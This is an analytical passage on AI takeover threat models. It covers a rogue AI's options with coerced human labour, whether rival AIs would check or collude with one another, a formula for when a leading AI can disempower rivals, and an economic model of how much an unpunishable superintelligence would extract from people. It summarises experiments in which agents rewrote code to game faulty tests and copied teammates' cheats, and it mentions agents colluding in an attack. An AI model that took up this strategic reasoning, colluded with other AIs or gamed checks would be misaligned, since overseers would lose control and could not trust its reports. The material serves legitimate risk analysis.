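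The AI could try forced labour, which can produce complicated things. By 1944 Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war in its economy, about a quarter of the workforce. Most of them were there against their will, and some built aircraft and rockets. But Germany had a very large number of loyal guards, policemen and foremen, and an AI without armed robots would first have to recruit its own.

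Unlike any earlier tyrant, the AI could watch every worker at once without losing concentration. That would help against strikes and open sabotage, but less against carelessness. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips will work (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If resentful staff let the success rate of each step fall to 99.5%, fewer than 1% will. The AI would have trouble telling who was being careless on purpose, and it could not easily replace engineers who had spent ten years learning the job.

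The AI would do better with workers who wanted the factory to succeed. They might want this because they did not know whom they were working for, which the AI would have to keep secret, or because they found its rule tolerable, which would require it to govern well enough that people did not try to get rid of it. It would need their cooperation until robots could replace them. If ten million robots were enough and it began with 10,000, the number would have to double about ten times, which would take about ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month.

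## Whether rival AIs or its own interests would restrain it

An AI that needed ten years to replace its human workers would have to stay in charge for all ten, while other companies and governments kept building their own AIs. Some of those AIs might be strong enough to stop it, even if no police force could. It might also restrain itself if it gained more by leaving people enough to live and work on than by taking everything.

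### Many AIs of similar strength

In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 Asterisk review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier objects that they assume a single superintelligent AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter, and that they barely defend this assumption. She writes that most safety researchers are much less convinced that one AI will suddenly surpass everyone else, and expect to deal with AIs that improve step by step. Even the scenario in *AI 2027* has several competing AIs.

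A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, points out that the book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until turning on people would succeed. Collier answered in the comments that she thinks there is a wide range of ability in which AIs would outdo human experts but could not take over alone. The outcome would then depend on how people responded, including people with AIs of their own.

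Some of those people would work for governments. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AI copies turn on their employer, includes little geopolitics. An army that feared a foreign AI would probably already have AIs guarding its own networks, and they would far outnumber the copies a rogue AI could run on a few rented servers.

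Rivals would also give an AI a reason to act early. Suppose it has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today, and that chance doubles every year. Suppose also that the number of AIs equally likely to take control if humanity is defeated, itself included, starts at one and triples every year. Its chance of ending up in charge is then 2% now, 1.3% next year and 0.9% the year after. It would do best to attack immediately, even though it would almost certainly fail and alert everyone to the danger. If the number of contenders grew more slowly than the chance of defeating humanity, it would do better to wait.

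### How long a lead would have to last

Bostrom, by contrast, argues that the first AI to pull ahead may stay ahead. In *Superintelligence* he expects the leading project to be perhaps a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, it would get there before the next project's AI had begun the same growth. If that growth took decades, several AIs would probably develop alongside each other, as Collier expects.

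Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, put this into a formula. They define an attack as anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence ready. If both AIs develop at the same pace, the leader wins when

attack time < rival's lag + defence time.

If the rival is 60 days behind the leader, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the leader can strike on day 6, but the rival's defence won't be ready until day 63. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the rival's defence is ready on day 18, before the leader can strike. With a little uncertainty added to each number, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance that a single AI ends up in control at almost 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

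A two-month lead, the gap between the American and Chinese projects in *AI 2027*, could therefore be decisive or nearly worthless. If the leader needed two years to build the robots and factories required to disable its rival, the rival would have 22 months to prepare. If the leader only had to break into the rival's data centre, it might need a few days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that computer attacks favour the attacker when both sides spend little, because the defender would have to find the same flaw as the attacker. A defender with the resources to find nearly all the flaws has the advantage.

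More rivals make the leading AI's task harder, because it has to divide its resources to fight them all and still beat every one in time. An AI that isn't sure it is the leader also has more reason to spend time on defence.

In late 2026 the gap between the top American AI companies did not look large, at least in mathematics, since unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But a small lead could matter more if AI took over AI research. If research moved ten times faster, a rival two months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes 20 months.

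### Whether AIs would side with one another

Karnofsky thinks the AIs might not need a leader. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. But he argues that if the AIs want different things from people and are willing to work together, only their numbers and resources compared with humans matter. He assumes this willingness without arguing for it, and he says little about how the AIs would coordinate beyond suggesting that they could email one another.

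The 2022 blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* argues that AIs will probably cooperate more with each other than with people, because they will have better tools for cooperation than people do. It compares this to the US constitution, which works partly because politicians find it hard to collude. One AI might, for example, let another inspect its weights before they agree to a deal. That would help only if the other AI could read intentions from weights, which human researchers can so far do only in part.

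AIs with different aims would also have to agree on who got what, and each would have to worry about the others cheating. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs solve this by building a joint successor.

Even a lasting balance among AIs might not protect people. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers, which distrusted one another, met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory. They invited no African ruler, and by 1914 they controlled about nine-tenths of the continent. Siam, which lay between British and French colonies, lost land to both empires but stayed independent, partly because each preferred it as a buffer against the other. People living among rival AIs could end up in a similar position, but only if each AI gained more from keeping them as a buffer than from conquering them.

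People might also ask friendly AIs to build defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued that such defences make the ending of *AI 2027* far from certain. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objects that the best AIs in that story are all allied, so if one defence were crucial, they could simply fail to produce it.

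Karnofsky has some hope of preventing such alliances. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he suggests rewarding some AIs only for finding problems that others could cause. An AI rewarded for reporting security flaws has little reason to hide one for later use, particularly if other AIs are searching for the same flaws. He also suggests making the AIs different from one another so that it is harder for them to coordinate.

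Variety among the AIs watching a suspect could make a report much more likely. If ten AIs each independently have a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If all ten are copies that reason identically from the same evidence, the chance may be only 30%. People would then have to decide whether to believe the report. Karnofsky compares these people to an eight-year-old who has hired two adults and must judge which one is lying.

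### What agents did when a teammate cheated

Vaid (2026) tested something close to this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. He fixed the designs of 17 experiments in advance, then gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

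Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Only 4% of these agents cheated when the file held only honest work, but 94% did when it held a cheat that the check had accepted.

Some of this was probably a response to the grading more than to the teammate. Vaid told some lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 out of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. In a team whose file was empty and whose instructions left this out, only 4 out of 68 cheated.

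In an experiment by Vaid, agents were much better at rejecting one another's cheating than at resisting a bad example. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed code written by other copies of itself and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat too.

Warnings helped if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the cheat had passed the check, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

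Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

Copying a cheat is very different from conspiring against people. Each of Vaid's agents got a passing score for itself without having to keep a secret, trust a promise or give anything up for its teammates. An AI guard that let an unfamiliar AI escape would be taking a risk for that AI's benefit, and these experiments do not measure how many would do that. They also covered only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

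Vaid's results weaken the hope that honest AIs would keep the others honest by example. The July attack on Hugging Face came closer to collusion, because those agents helped one another deliberately, and the few that objected did not stop it. A company that wanted its AIs to check one another would do better to use them as reviewers, use models from several developers, and keep rejected work where other agents could not read it. Vaid has not tested keeping rejected work hidden, but the recommendation follows from his results.

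### An AI that people cannot punish

If rivals failed to stop it, an AI might still hold back for its own benefit. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes this argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), while granting most of what pessimists believe. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. He then removes people's protections from the scenario one by one.

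In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity. Suppose buying the zinc is worth 6 to the AI and stealing it is worth 10, or 5 if people punish the theft. If people lose 8 from a theft and would lose 3 by punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI buys. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals. A country that relied on the AI for its food supply might well lose more by punishing a theft than by putting up with it.

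In the next case the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring regions. People can move there and take some of their production with them. If the AI took everything, they would leave for good, so it takes as much as it can without driving them away. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less and that the AI can't stop people from leaving, but rulers often can. After about 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, its government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in.

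In the third case, people can't leave for another AI, either because one AI has no equals or because the AIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why a bandit who settles down to rule a valley takes a smaller share of what its people have than one who is passing through. Suppose people produce 100 units of zinc a year. If the AI takes all of it, they lose the means and the will to produce much, and it can take only 10 a year from then on. If it takes 40, they keep working and it can take 40 every year.

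| | First year | Total after 3 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everything | 100 | 120 | 190 |
| Takes 40 a year | 40 | 120 | 400 |

An AI that expects to rule for more than three years does better by taking less, unless it cares much more about the present than the future. Let *δ* be the value it puts today on a unit it will get next year. If *S* is what it gains by taking everything, *T* what it gains each year by taxing, and *s* what it can take each year after people are ruined, it prefers to tax when

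*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With the numbers above, *δ* has to be at least 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. The same condition applies in the second case, where *s* is what remains after people have fled. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily meet this condition, since an AI with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, might make a powerful AI more destructive.

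In the last case, the AI has no long-term stake in people and only one chance to take from them, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. People respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. If ignoring people is worth 4 to the AI and a completed trade is worth 8, it will pay first as long as it values a delayed trade at least half as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they stay poor. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's research on how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

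This last result depends on an assumption that changes between the cases. In the second and third, the AI gains more from robbing people who have already fled or been ruined than from paying them a fair price. In the fourth, it gains more from paying, because people have so little that robbing them isn't worth the effort. If robbery were still the better option, the AI would take even the subsistence goods. The fourth case also assumes that the AI can steal goods but can't force people to work, although an AI too strong to punish could probably do both.

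Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three failures together: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it is impatient.

### When taking less stops paying

These protections can undermine one another. A ruler that expects a rival to seize its territory has less reason to leave anything for next year. Suppose the AI in the third case has a *δ* of 0.9, well above the threshold, but there is a 40% chance each year that another AI will drive it out. Next year's zinc is then worth only 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, times as much to the AI as this year's, so the AI does better to take everything now. Competition therefore helps people most when they can move easily and the AIs cannot easily conquer one another.

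A ruler's self-interest also protects people poorly if the ruler misjudges what they can spare. Mao Zedong's government had good reason to want productive peasants, but during the Great Leap Forward local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain that people needed to eat, and tens of millions died. An AI might measure harvests more accurately, but it would also have to deal with workers who misreported what they had.

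Thompson's AI also protects people only to the extent that doing so raises output. He argues that even an AI that enslaved humanity would provide food, medicine and education if these raised production. But it would have no such reason to feed anyone too old or too ill to work, or to keep eight billion people alive if two billion could produce nearly as much.

The argument is weakest where an AI can replace human work. Thompson assumes in a footnote that the AI would still leave jobs like zinc mining to people, much as the tax lawyer in Salib and Goldstein's example hires an accountant. But people take up land that machines could use. If people on a piece of land gave the AI 40 units a year, and robots there could deliver 60 after their own upkeep, the AI would lose 20 units a year by leaving the land to people.

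A patient AI would then have more reason to replace people than an impatient one. If replacing them took 100 units, the AI would recover those units in five years. An impatient AI might not bother, but one that expected to rule for centuries would. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands had owned their estates for generations and expected to keep them, but in the early nineteenth century they evicted thousands of tenant farmers because sheep farmers paid higher rents.

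Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm if the two sides could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. But an AI that already ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories might be able to take anything it still wanted from people.
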